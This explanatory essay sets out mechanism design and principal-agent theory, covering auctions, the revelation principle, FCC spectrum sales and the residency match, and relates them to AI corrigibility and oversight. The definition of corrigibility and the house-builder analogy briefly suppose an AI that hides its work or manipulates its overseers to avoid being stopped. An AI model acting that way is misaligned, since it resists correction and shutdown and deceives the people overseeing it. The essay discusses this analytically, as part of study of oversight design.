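# Mechanism design and principal-agent theory as economics that designs, and their bearing on AI corrigibility and oversight

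## The claim that economics only describes, and the designer's question

Mechanism design and principal-agent theory are branches of economics that address the designer's question of what rules, contract or rights someone should choose so that self-interested agents produce a wanted result. Mechanism design covers auctions, elections, taxes and other arrangements whose participants know things that the organiser does not. Principal-agent theory covers delegation, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who may have other aims. Work on mechanism design began with a 1960 paper by Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for work in the field.

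The theory of AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want them to do, includes the problems of corrigibility and oversight. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge of it. Oversight is the work of checking and correcting what an AI system does, including work that the overseer could not have done. An economist new to these problems may well think of an employer, an employee and a contract, and may ask whether alignment theorists are reinventing a subject that already has textbooks. Alignment researchers sometimes answer that their question is different because they want to know how to build an agent, while academics study how agents behave.

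If the claim that economics only describes is right, an alignment researcher loses little by not reading the economics. If it is wrong, several decades of theorems about delegation may apply, and researchers would need to find out which of their assumptions an AI system breaks.

### The reply in decision theory

The best-documented version of the exchange concerns philosophy. In November 2019, Buck Shlegeris took questions from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. One reader asked why academic experts seemed so sceptical of the work on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment.

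Decision theory is the study of what it is rational to choose. Causal decision theory, one of the main academic positions, holds that a choice is rational only if it causes the largest expected gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had proposed a rival, functional decision theory. Roughly, it tells an agent to choose as though it were fixing the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure matters, including in the calculations of anyone who predicts it. The two theories disagree about a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem. A predictor who never errs lets an agent take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes causes a gain of $1,000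 in either case, and causal decision theory recommends it. Agents who follow that advice leave with $1,000, while agents who take only the closed box, as functional decision theory recommends, leave with $1,000,000.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal, which rejected it, and then published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He wanted to explain why the theory has trouble "gaining traction in academic philosophy", which he treated as a separate question from whether it is wrong, though he thought it was wrong too. Shlegeris found the arguments against the theory unpersuasive, but he guessed that one complaint was completely legitimate, that Yudkowsky and Soares had not engaged properly with earlier philosophers such as David Gauthier. This comes close to conceding that they reinvented earlier work. He defended the theory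 by saying that it had a different purpose, since academic decision theorists do not much care how to write down a theory that would have good outcomes if someone created an intelligent agent that used it. He said that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, held a similar view and thought the disagreement was mostly about which questions decision theory should answer.

Ben Garfinkel, who described himself in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished two questions in the comments under Shlegeris's post. Academic decision theorists, he wrote, want a criterion that settles whether a decision is rational, while AI safety researchers want to know what algorithm it would be rational to build into a machine. The answers can differ even for someone who fully accepts causal decision theory. Suppose such a person is building a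 machine that will face Newcomb's problem next week. Building one that takes a single box causes the predictor to fill that box, so by the causal criterion it is rational to build that machine, even though its later choice will be irrational by the same criterion. Garfinkel concluded that safety researchers have no pressing need to settle the academic question or engage with its literature, because the rival criteria mostly agree about what to build.

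Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, objected that "what makes a decision good inside an AI?" and "what makes a decision good inside a brain?" are the same question. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, and he saw no reason why the rules of good choice should differ. He also placed MIRI's work in success-first decision theory, an academic tradition whose members, including Gauthier, judge a theory by how well its followers do, and he admitted that the paper had explained this context poorly. He said MIRI wanted to understand good reasoning, much as philosophers do, and was not choosing a decision theory to install in future AI systems. Garfinkel answered that he had meant to contrast a criterion of rightness with a procedure for making decisions, not brains with machines, and that this contrast applies to people as well.

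Garfinkel's distinction is sound. Whether it excuses anyone from the reading depends on his further claim that the criteria agree about what to build, and Bensinger gave a counterexample to that claim. He imagined a voter who, at twenty, switches to whatever decision rule causal decision theory recommends adopting. She will cooperate with people because their thinking came to resemble hers after she turned twenty, but not because of a resemblance that goes back to a shared childhood. Someone who follows functional decision theory treats both kinds of resemblance alike. So the academic question about criteria does affect the engineering question about machines, if only in odd cases. And anyone who asks what to build still needs a standard for judging the result, which is what the academics have been arguing about.

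### Whether economists only describe

The reply carries over to economics only if economists describe and forecast but leave design to others, a premise the philosophical version did not need. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to this premise. It divides the theory of agents into normative work, on how to build an ideal agent in principle, and descriptive work, on understanding the agents people encounter in the wild. In reply to a commenter, mattmacdermott distinguished building a perfect chess algorithm from summarising how an arbitrary algorithm plays, which one could attempt without even knowing the rules. Economics comes up once, on the descriptive side, in a question about whether models of agency will prove as accurate as physics or "just a rough guide, like the models of economics". That remark is about accuracy,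 and it would be unfair to read it as a claim that economists never design anything.

The best case for the claim that economics only describes draws on Milton Friedman. His essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966), first published in 1953, describes a "positive" economics whose task is to supply generalisations that correctly predict the consequences of any change in circumstances. Friedman holds that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. He also argues that most policy disagreements among disinterested citizens come from different predictions. In his example, both sides of the minimum-wage debate want everyone to earn a living wage, but they disagree about whether a legal minimum would lift more people out of poverty than it throws out of work. If economists could settle the forecast, much of the policy dispute would end. A separate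 science of design then looks almost unnecessary, since economists forecast what each proposed rule would do and the public picks one.

Friedman wrote that economics "can be, and in part is, a positive science", which is a weaker claim than that economics only describes. He opened the essay with a division taken from John Neville Keynes, who had distinguished a science of what is, a science of what ought to be, and an art, "a system of rules for the attainment of a given end". The designer's question belongs to the art. Friedman held that the art cannot be independent of positive economics, because any policy conclusion rests on a prediction. He was right, since a designer should not choose a rule without being able to predict how people will respond to it. But forecasting the effects of rules and then choosing among them works only for rules that somebody has already proposed, such as a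 minimum wage. The set of possible rules is vast, and nobody has proposed most of them.

The claim that economics only describes is, however, a fair account of what most economists do, and the founders of mechanism design agreed.

### The institution as the unknown

Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) wrote in *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* that economic analysis has traditionally treated the economic system as a given. The word "design" in their title refers to treating the system's structure as the unknown to be solved for. The problem is typically to find a system that is better than the existing one in some sense the theorist has to specify. They thought this ambition was at least as old as Plato's *Republic*. The tools were new and drew on ideas from computer theory, control science, public administration and game theory.

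Hurwicz arrived at this through a debate that peaked in the 1930s. According to Maskin (2007) in *Mechanism Design*, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planning, done properly, could match or perhaps surpass the free market, while Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied that it could come close. Hurwicz found the debate frustrating because central terms such as "decentralization" were undefined. Comparing a planning bureau with a market requires a single description that fits both.

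He supplied it in 1960. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) summarises his definition of a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages to each other or to a central point, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. If *n* participants send messages *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ, the outcome is *x* = *h*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ), where the function *h* is the mechanism. A message can be a bid, a vote or a factory manager's report on capacity. Markets and planning bureaus are then particular choices of *h*, and one can ask whether another choice would do better than either.

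The first researchers to take this up mostly studied how much communication and computation a mechanism required, and set incentives aside. Hurwicz added incentives in a second paper in 1972. Each participant has a *type*, meaning what it privately knows about itself, such as its preferences or abilities, and will send misleading messages if it benefits from doing so. Hurwicz called a mechanism *incentive compatible* when every participant does best by reporting its type truthfully, whatever the others do. (Later economists extended the idea to agents who also take actions that nobody observes, and who must find it best to follow instructions.) Hurwicz also proved that in a standard exchange economy, no incentive-compatible mechanism can both leave every participant at least as well off as if they had stayed out and produce outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else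 worse off.

In his Nobel lecture, Maskin called mechanism design the "engineering" side of economic theory. Much theoretical work explains or forecasts the results of an existing institution, whereas the designer starts with the desired result and looks for an institution that would produce it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Eric S. Maskin Awarded Nobel Prize in Economics* uses Friedman's vocabulary to give Maskin's view that this reverses the direction of positive, or predictive, economics. On Maskin's account, much of the field works on three problems: when a designer can find an incentive-compatible mechanism for a given goal, what the mechanism looks like, and when theory rules one out. A theorem called the revelation principle lets economists narrow the search from all possible mechanisms to those in which agents only report their types, and do so truthfully.

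### Delegation, with a house as the example

In one of Maskin's examples, a buyer hires a builder to put up a house. The buyer is the principal, the builder is the agent, and the contract is the mechanism, a fixed rule that turns what the builder reports or does into payments and permissions. The builder's type includes skill and true costs, which the buyer cannot see. Economists call this problem *hidden information*, or adverse selection. A buyer who offers a single flat price will tend to attract builders for whom that price is generous. Once work begins, there is also *hidden action*, or moral hazard, because the buyer is not there to watch the insulation go into the walls. The buyer can reduce the first problem by offering several contracts and learning something from the one the builder picks. The buyer can reduce the second by tying part of the pay to something visible that careful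 work makes more likely, such as a low heating bill in the first winter.

In the same picture, a corrigible AI is a builder who stops when the buyer says to, without hiding the half-finished extension or scaring the buyer out of the decision with stories about resale value. Oversight is the inspection, which is hardest for a buyer who knows nothing about wiring.

The house example also shows where the alignment researchers' reply is partly right. The buyer writes the contract but takes the builder's preferences as given. Hurwicz's participants likewise arrive with their preferences in place, and the designer can only set the rules around them. The developers of an AI system set rules around it too, but they also train it, which gives them some unreliable influence over what it ends up wanting. Oversight is part of those rules and translates into economic terms fairly easily. Corrigibility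 is a disposition of the agent, and an economist tends to ask first which rules would make a self-interested agent *act* as if it had that disposition. Someone who can shape the agent directly can also, at least in theory, try to instill the disposition itself. This difference between the two fields is real, but it is much smaller than the difference between describing and designing, and alignment researchers still have plenty of reasons to read the economics.

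### Three senses of "constructive"

Calling a theory constructive can mean that its authors asked what to build, that they wrote down an explicit rule complete enough for somebody else to carry out, or that somebody built the system and ran it with participants who could gain by gaming it. It helps to keep these meanings separate because it is easy to credit economists with answering a design question when they have only asked it.

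In 1972, Hurwicz asked for a mechanism that met certain conditions and proved that none exists. His theorem is constructive only in the question it starts from, but it is still useful because it shows designers that they must give up one of the conditions.

Maskin gives a small example of an explicit rule that can be checked by hand. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on whether people give the future little weight (state 1) or a lot (state 2).

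| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not. It could ask them which state it is and toss a coin between oil and gas if their answers differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she would always answer "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he would always answer "state 1". The authority would therefore always toss the coin and get the right fuel half the time.

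Now let Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob, at the same moment, chooses Left or Right, and let this table settle the fuel:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice can work this out, and she prefers oil to nuclear power, so she chooses Top and the result is oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so Bob must choose between nuclear power and gas, and he chooses Right to get gas. The authority gets the fuel it wanted in both states without learning which state it was in.

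The rule relies on some strong assumptions. The authority must know how each consumer ranks the fuels in each state, even though it does not know the state. Alice and Bob must know each other's rankings and reason correctly about them. The authority also needs *commitment*, the ability to bind itself to a rule before the agents act. Coal and nuclear power are in the table only to make the wrong moves unattractive, but if a mistake by Alice or Bob led to one of them, the authority would have to adopt it.

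A small change to the example makes the goal impossible to achieve. Suppose Bob ranks nuclear power first, then oil, coal and gas, in both states. Alice always ranks gas first and oil second, and only the order of her last two fuels changes between states. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Under any rule, if a pair of choices produces oil in state 1 and neither person can gain by changing their own choice, the same will be true in state 2. Bob's preferences are the same, and gas is still the only fuel Alice prefers to oil. If she could get gas by changing her choice, she would already have done so in state 1. Maskin proved the general result that a mechanism can achieve a goal in this way only if the goal satisfies a condition called monotonicity.

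Maskin invented the energy authority as a teaching example, so it does not show that a design has worked in use. Agreement between a theorem and common practice does not show this either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that economists have found conditions under which familiar auction forms maximise the seller's expected revenue, but sellers had settled on those forms before economists proved the theorem. Here design theory explains an institution that already existed, which is positive economics. The Academy also gives a more surprising example. When people may opt out of a public project and the decision to start it must be unanimous, the probability of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that all could gain. French villages required unanimity for draining marshes and enclosing open fields, while English villages did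 not and took such decisions much earlier. A theorem about what a designer can achieve therefore also helps explain why English farming grew faster than French farming between 1600 and 1800.

By the same measure, the alignment theory that prompted the different-questions reply has been less constructive than the reply implies. Garfinkel read the work on decision theory as a search for what to build, but Bensinger, who was closer to it, wrote that MIRI cared more about general truths of good reasoning than about fully specifying an algorithm. The most ambitious hope of normative agent theory was to understand ideal agency well enough for researchers to assemble a safe AI by hand. In mattmacdermott's judgement, that hope had "fallen by the wayside" by 2023 because ordinary machine learning was advancing too fast for anyone to build one by hand.

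## Spectrum auctions and the medical residency match

In July 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began selling radio licences in an auction that economists had helped to design. In March 1998 the clearinghouse that places new American doctors in hospitals completed its first match with an algorithm by the economist Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson. Both systems ran at full scale with participants who could gain by gaming them, so they count as economics that designs in the most demanding sense. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much of either system came from theory.

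### Truthful bids and the revelation principle

William Vickrey analysed the second-price auction in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three people value a painting at 10, 7 and 4, and each bids that amount. The woman who values it at 10 wins, pays 7 and gains 3. She would have paid the same with any other bid above 7, and she would have lost the painting with a bid below 7. The man who values it at 7 could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him.

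The argument holds for any numbers and any guesses about rivals. Call a bidder's value *v* and the highest rival bid *p*. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she then pays, so every winning bid brings her *v* − *p*, which is a gain if *v* is above *p* and a loss if *v* is below it. A bid of *v* therefore wins exactly when winning is worthwhile. The auctioneer must be committed to charging the highest real rival bid, because one who opened the envelopes and invented a rival bid of 9.99 would collect almost 3 more, and bidders who expected this would stop bidding their values.

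Truthfulness may look like a peculiarity of Vickrey's rule, but by the revelation principle a designer can insist on it without giving up any outcome. Take any mechanism *h*, however complicated, with an equilibrium in which an agent of type *θ*ᵢ sends the message *s*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ). Now build a new mechanism *g* that asks agents only for their types and then sends those messages for them:

*g*(*θ*₁, …, *θ*ₙ) = *h*(*s*₁(*θ*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*θ*ₙ))

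If everyone is truthful, *g* produces the same outcome that *h* produced. If one agent claims a false type *θ*′ᵢ while the others are truthful, she gets what she would have got under *h* by sending *s*ᵢ(*θ*′ᵢ). Because the original messages were an equilibrium, sending that message would not have made her better off under *h*, so lying does not make her better off under *g*.

A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays her own bid illustrates the construction. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each does best in equilibrium to bid half her value. In the truthful version, the auctioneer asks each bidder for her value and enters half of it as her bid. Maskin's fuel table is also a truthful mechanism once Top and Left are relabeled "state 1" and Bottom and Right "state 2". Alice and Bob also had to name the state under the coin-toss rule that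 failed, and the two rules differ only in what happens when their answers disagree.

The proof shows that a truthful equilibrium exists, but it does not rule out others in which people lie. It also assumes that agents trust the designer to use their reports only as promised, and that the designer can list the possible types, which is a strong assumption for an AI system whose aims nobody knows.

### The seller's best auction, and two impossibilities

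In 1981 Roger Myerson used the revelation principle to find the best of all conceivable auctions for a seller who wants the most revenue. Take the same two bidders, with independent values between 0 and 1, and a seller to whom the item is worth nothing. A second-price auction earns the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average. Now let the seller refuse any bid below a reserve price *r*. With probability 2*r*(1 − *r*) exactly one bidder clears the reserve and pays *r*. With probability (1 − *r*)² both do, and the winner pays *r* + (1 − *r*)/3 on average. Adding these up gives

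*R*(*r*) = 1/3 + *r*² − (4/3)*r*³

which is largest at *r* = 1/2, where expected revenue is 5/12.

Myerson proved that no other auction earns more expected revenue than this one, whatever its fees, rounds or payment rules. In any incentive-compatible auction that gives a bidder of value 0 no profit, expected revenue equals the average of 2*v* − 1, where *v* is the winning bidder's value, counting zero when nobody wins. A bidder's "virtual value", 2*v* − 1, is lower than *v* because a seller who sells to bidders with modest values must leave some profit to those with high values, who would otherwise pretend their values were modest. The seller should sell only when the virtual value is positive, that is, when *v* exceeds 1/2.

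The seller earns more this way, but one time in four both values fall below 1/2 and she keeps an item she has no use for. She will then be tempted to try again at a lower price, and bidders who foresee that will hold back in the first round. She can therefore earn the 5/12 only if she can commit to not offering the item again.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem that limits what any designer can do. It covers rules that pick one outcome from people's rankings, where at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order. If telling the truth is always everyone's best policy under such a rule, the rule must make one person a dictator whose favourite always wins. The theorem does not apply to Vickrey's auction, which rules out some rankings by assuming that all bidders prefer to pay less and that losers do not care who won.

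When a seller privately knows her cost *c*, a buyer privately knows his value *v*, and either number might be larger, even payments can't secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy or forced participation. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in 1983. The difficulty is that the seller has a reason to overstate her cost and the buyer to understate his value. A broker could make both honest by charging the buyer *c* and paying the seller *v* whenever *v* is higher, but would lose *v* − *c* on every trade. If both numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the loss averages 1/6 across all pairs, including those that don't trade. The best unsubsidised mechanism with voluntary participation in this case allows trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

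### Selling the airwaves

Congress ordered the spectrum auctions in 1993. The FCC had previously given licences away, through hearings until 1981 and then by lottery. Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, writes that both procedures led to rent-seeking and long delays. The FCC had about a year to produce a replacement.

The FCC chose an open auction with rising bids, in which winners paid what they had bid, over Vickrey's sealed-bid, second-price auction. New Zealand had tried second-price auctions for spectrum, and advisers concluded from its experience that a government would look foolish selling licences for less than it knew firms would pay. There was also a theoretical reason to avoid sealed bids. Nobody knew what a licence for a new service was worth, so the winner was likely to be whoever had overestimated most, a hazard called the winner's curse. Bidders who see rivals' bids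 learn something about rivals' estimates and can bid less cautiously.

The harder problem was that licences can be worth more together. In Roth's example, a firm values licences A and B at 100 million each if it gets both, but at 50 million each if it gets just one. If the licences sell one after the other, the firm must bid on A without knowing whether it will get B. Preston McAfee, working for Airtouch Communications, and Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, working for Pacific Bell, proposed selling all the licences simultaneously and keeping bidding open on all of them until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Milgrom and Wilson added an activity rule to stop firms from concealing their interest until the end. A firm that did not keep bidding on enough licences lost the right to bid on many later.

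Some of the FCC's most useful auction rules were responses to failures in earlier auctions. In an Australian sale of satellite-television licences, a newcomer submitted the highest bid and also several of the next highest. It withdrew them one by one and bought the licences at a much lower price. In response, the FCC required deposits and made anyone who withdrew a winning bid liable for the difference between that bid and the final price. American bidders later used the last three digits of their bids to identify particular licences and threaten rivals, until the FCC restricted bids to preset increments in 1997.

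By 2002 the FCC had run more than two dozen of these auctions and raised many billions of dollars. The stated aim, however, was to get licences to the firms that could use them best, and revenue is poor evidence of that. One paging licence sold for $80 million in 1994, for $20 million in 1999 and for about $3.6 million in a liquidation two years later, though Roth points out that a fall in price does not prove a winner's curse. Klemperer wrote in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002) that many auctions, including some that leading academics had helped to design, "have worked very badly".

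### Buying out the television stations

The incentive auction of 2016–17 makes a stronger case, because the FCC had to buy the spectrum from television stations before it could sell it to mobile carriers. Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, explain why ordinary bargaining would have failed. Clearing channels 38 to 51 could require agreement from eight or more owners in a single city and hundreds across the country, and each could hold out for a very high price. The same need for unanimous agreement delayed the draining of French marshes.

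Evan Kwerel of the FCC suggested a way around the veto that each station owner held. The government would not force any station off the air, but it could require a station to change channels at government expense. If the station on channel 24 sold its rights, the station on channel 48 could move there. Owners therefore had to compete to sell. In the reverse auction, the price offered to stations fell each round, and stations could stay in or drop out. Those still in when prices stopped falling sold their rights. In a forward auction, carriers bid for the cleared frequencies. The amount of spectrum that changed hands depended on the bids in both auctions.

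The owner of one station had a simple best strategy, which was to stay in the auction while the offer exceeded the licence's value to them and then leave. In *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, Milgrom and Segal prove that auctions of this kind stay truthful even when groups of bidders coordinate, reveal little about what winners would have accepted, and can work within a budget. Vickrey's auction lacks these properties, and it would also have required solving an optimisation problem too large to compute. The proof covers only "single-minded" bidders, such as the owner of one station. An owner of several stations might still gain by holding one back to raise the price of the others.

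Bidding ended in March 2017 and raised gross revenue of $19.8 billion for 70 megahertz, according to the FCC announcement reproduced in TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* (2017). Another 14 megahertz went to unlicensed use, bringing the total cleared to 84. The owners of 175 stations received $10.05 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TV Broadcast Incentive Auction*. TV Technology's *987 Stations Displaced, 175 Broadcasters to Split $10 Billion* reports that $7.3 billion went to the Treasury and $1.75 billion was set aside for relocating stations. Fortune (2017) reported that bidding had stopped well short of many analysts' first forecasts, and the total disappointed some observers.

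Efficiency is a better test than forecasts. Carriers paid $19.3 billion after discounts, so the spectrum was worth at least that much to them. Stations accepted about $10 billion, so giving it up cost them no more than that. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that the auction created a large amount of value, and the difference exceeds the relocation costs. They write as insiders, since Ausubel helped design the auction and their company built its software, and the comparison leaves out viewers who lost a channel. But the figures come from choices made with real money at stake, and the claim that the 1994 licences reached the right firms had no comparable support.

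### Matching doctors to hospitals

Hospitals set new doctors' salaries before the match, so there is no bidding. Before this system existed, hospitals competed for good students by hiring earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s they were signing students two years before graduation. Medical schools then withheld transcripts until an agreed date, but the scramble moved to the deadline because students held on to one offer while waiting for a better one. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program, which collects students' and hospitals' rankings of each other.

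The method at its centre is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley analysed in 1962. Suppose three students and three hospitals, with one place each, submit these rankings:

| Rank | Ann | Ben | Cho | City | Lake | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City | City | Lake | Cho | Ann | Ann |
| 2 | Lake | Hill | City | Ben | Cho | Ben |
| 3 | Hill | Lake | Hill | Ann | Ben | Cho |

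All three apply to their first choices. City holds Ben's application and rejects Ann's, while Lake holds Cho's. Ann applies to Lake, which prefers her and drops Cho. Cho applies to City, which drops Ben, and Ben applies to Hill. No applications remain, so Ann goes to Lake, Ben to Hill and Cho to City.

The result is *stable* for any rankings, meaning that no student and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. If a student prefers some hospital to her own, she has already applied there, and it rejected her for students it ranked higher.

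Honest ranking is safe for students only if hospitals defer their acceptances. If hospitals had accepted students for good in the first round, Lake would have taken Cho, and Ann would have ended up at Hill. She would have done better to rank Lake first. Under deferred acceptance, ranking a more competitive hospital first doesn't hurt her chances at Lake. Roth proved in 1982 that truthful ranking is always best for the side that applies, and that no algorithm can guarantee both stability and truthfulness for everyone.

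Stability also seems to matter in practice. British regions tried several clearinghouses for new doctors from the 1960s. The stable ones in Edinburgh and Cardiff lasted. Newcastle ranked possible pairs by multiplying the two sides' rankings, which can give unstable results. It abandoned the scheme, and Birmingham and Sheffield abandoned similar ones. Unstable schemes survived in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, but these were tiny markets, each serving one medical school.

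Towns differ in many ways, so John Kagel and Roth tested two of the algorithms in the laboratory. Groups of twelve people played firms and workers, and matching early cost each party $1 or $2. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, half the sessions used Edinburgh's algorithm and half used Newcastle's for fifteen more rounds. By the last five rounds, early matching had fallen under Edinburgh's algorithm but not under Newcastle's.

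By the mid-1990s, American medical students suspected that the residency match favoured hospitals, whose offers drove the algorithm, and that clever applicants could game it. The programme's board commissioned a new design in the autumn of 1995, as Roth and Peranson recount in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*.

Couples were the main technical difficulty. About 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year were in couples who wanted jobs near each other. Until 1983 the clearinghouse placed one partner first and then looked for a nearby job for the other. A couple might get one excellent job and one poor job in Boston when two New York hospitals would have taken them. Letting couples rank pairs of jobs helps, but the proof that the matching is stable no longer holds. Suppose a hospital rejects Dan to make room for one partner in a couple. If the other partner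 then loses a place elsewhere, the couple move on together, and the hospital is left with a vacancy and regrets rejecting Dan. Roth had shown in 1984 that with couples a stable matching may not exist.

The new algorithm starts with students applying to hospitals. When a couple's withdrawal opens a place at a hospital that has already rejected applicants it would now accept, the algorithm puts the hospital on a list to check later and repairs the instabilities one at a time. No theorem guarantees that the process will end, but Roth and Peranson ran it on the rankings from past years and it found a stable matching every time. Changing the order in which it handled applicants affected about one match in 10,000.

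Whether the match favoured students or hospitals turned out to affect very few applicants. In each of five past years, between 14 and 21 applicants, about one in a thousand, would have got a different job if students had made the offers instead of hospitals. Roth and Peranson worried that the number looked small only because participants were already misstating their preferences. They simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences, and again found that few applicants were affected whenever each ranked only a few employers in a large market. Real applicants list only places where they have had interviews, usually fewer than 15. The board adopted the algorithm in May 1997 with little controversy.

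### How much came from theory

Roth compares market design to building a suspension bridge. Newton's physics explains the curve of the cables on the assumption that beams are perfectly rigid and gravity is the only force. Engineers also need to know about metal fatigue, soil and wind, and they learn much of this from models and tests. When Roth took on the residency match, none of the theorems in his own textbook applied to a market with couples. The counterexamples did apply, but they showed only what could go wrong, not how often. He writes that design needed "a sense of magnitudes", which theory lacked and computation supplied. The simple theory proved a better guide than he had reason to expect.

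Theory left more questions open in the design of spectrum auctions. The designers debated whether firms should be able to bid for whole packages of licences. Package bidding would protect a firm that wants two licences together from winning only one, but it puts small bidders at a disadvantage, because they must jointly outbid a national firm while each hopes the others will pay. The number of possible packages also doubles with every extra licence. Analysis did not settle the debate, but in laboratory tests the simultaneous auction became less efficient as the value of holding licences together rose, while package bidding stayed efficient but took many more rounds. For a sale planned for 2002, the FCC compromised by allowing each bidder up to twelve packages.

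Philosophers of science have argued that economists did not derive the 1994 auction from game theory. Francesco Guala stressed the role of experimenters at the California Institute of Technology, who built working versions of the auction and found faults that no model had predicted. Anna Alexandrova argued that the models' assumptions did not hold for the real auction, so the models could only suggest possible causal relationships, and experiments had to establish which ones held in this setting. Edward Nik-Khah, a historian of economics, argued that the design served the telecommunications companies that had hired many of the game theorists better than it served the public goals that Congress had set.

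The designers concede much of this. Roth quotes the conclusion of McAfee and John McMillan, who advised the FCC, that "the real value of the theory is in developing intuition". He credits FCC staff with months of work on detailed rules, and leaves "a more careful historian" to find out whether economists' views on package bidding followed their clients' interests. Guala and Alexandrova therefore describe much the same division of labour as Roth, but give theory less credit. Nik-Khah's objection is different, and better experiments would not answer it. A designer's question always includes somebody's idea of a good result, and in 1994 the people proposing answers worked for the bidders.

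By 2017, theory played a larger part. *Deferred-Acceptance Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2017) places the FCC's reverse auction in a class named after Gale and Shapley's deferred-acceptance procedure. The auction's main properties are proved as theorems, but the evidence that it came close to the efficient result at low cost comes from simulations.

### Bidders who misreport anyway

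Some people misreport their preferences even when truthful reporting is provably their best strategy. In a second-price auction experiment by Kagel and Dan Levin, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below it. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this experiment as a benchmark. The stakes are higher in the residency match than in a laboratory, yet Alex Rees-Jones found that a noticeable minority of applicants submitted rankings at odds with their own preferences.

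People do better in a rising-clock auction, where they need only decide whether to stay in, than in Vickrey's sealed-bid auction, even though the incentives are the same. Shengwu Li explained the difference in 2017 by defining an *obviously* strategy-proof mechanism. In such a mechanism, at any point where a participant might depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A clock bidder can therefore see that the truthful strategy is best without working through what others might do, which a sealed bidder has to do. The incentive auction, with its falling prices, is also obviously strategy-proof for single-minded sellers.

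In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran the same tests on language models, using second-price auctions among three bidders with values between $0 and $49. They chose four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because these still made enough mistakes to study. All four bid too low on average, by between $0.50 and $5.30, whereas people tend to bid too high. The models' written plans most often proposed bidding just under value to keep a margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. Switching to a rising-clock auction cut the average shortfall to between $0.10 and $1.20. Telling the models that a bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the typical error from $3.20 to $1.95, although none of the 600 plans written after that hint repeated the point.

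Stronger models behave more like the agents in the theorems. GPT-5 bid its exact value, and so did Claude Sonnet 5 until Zhu and colleagues reworded the rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Sonnet's average error then jumped to $8.70, while GPT-5 was unaffected. In many cases, Sonnet had mistaken the auction for a different one and correctly derived the best strategy for that one. Greater ability can thus remove ordinary human errors, but the designer may still depend on the agent understanding which game it is in.

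### What the designs take for granted

Participants in these markets could find out the rules beforehand. The FCC's *Expanding the Economic and Innovation Opportunities of Spectrum Through Incentive Auctions* (2014) set out rules for the incentive auction almost two years before bidding opened, and Roth posted interim reports online while he worked on the match.

The auctions also relied on someone to collect the money. In one early sale the FCC let winners pay in generous instalments, and all the major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy. A bid carries no information about value if the bidder can walk away from it, so Vickrey's argument fails. The residency match needs less enforcement because it is stable, which means that any hospital a student would rather join prefers the doctors it already has. Stability is therefore more useful than a payment rule to a designer who doubts that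 courts or contracts will hold an agent to its word.

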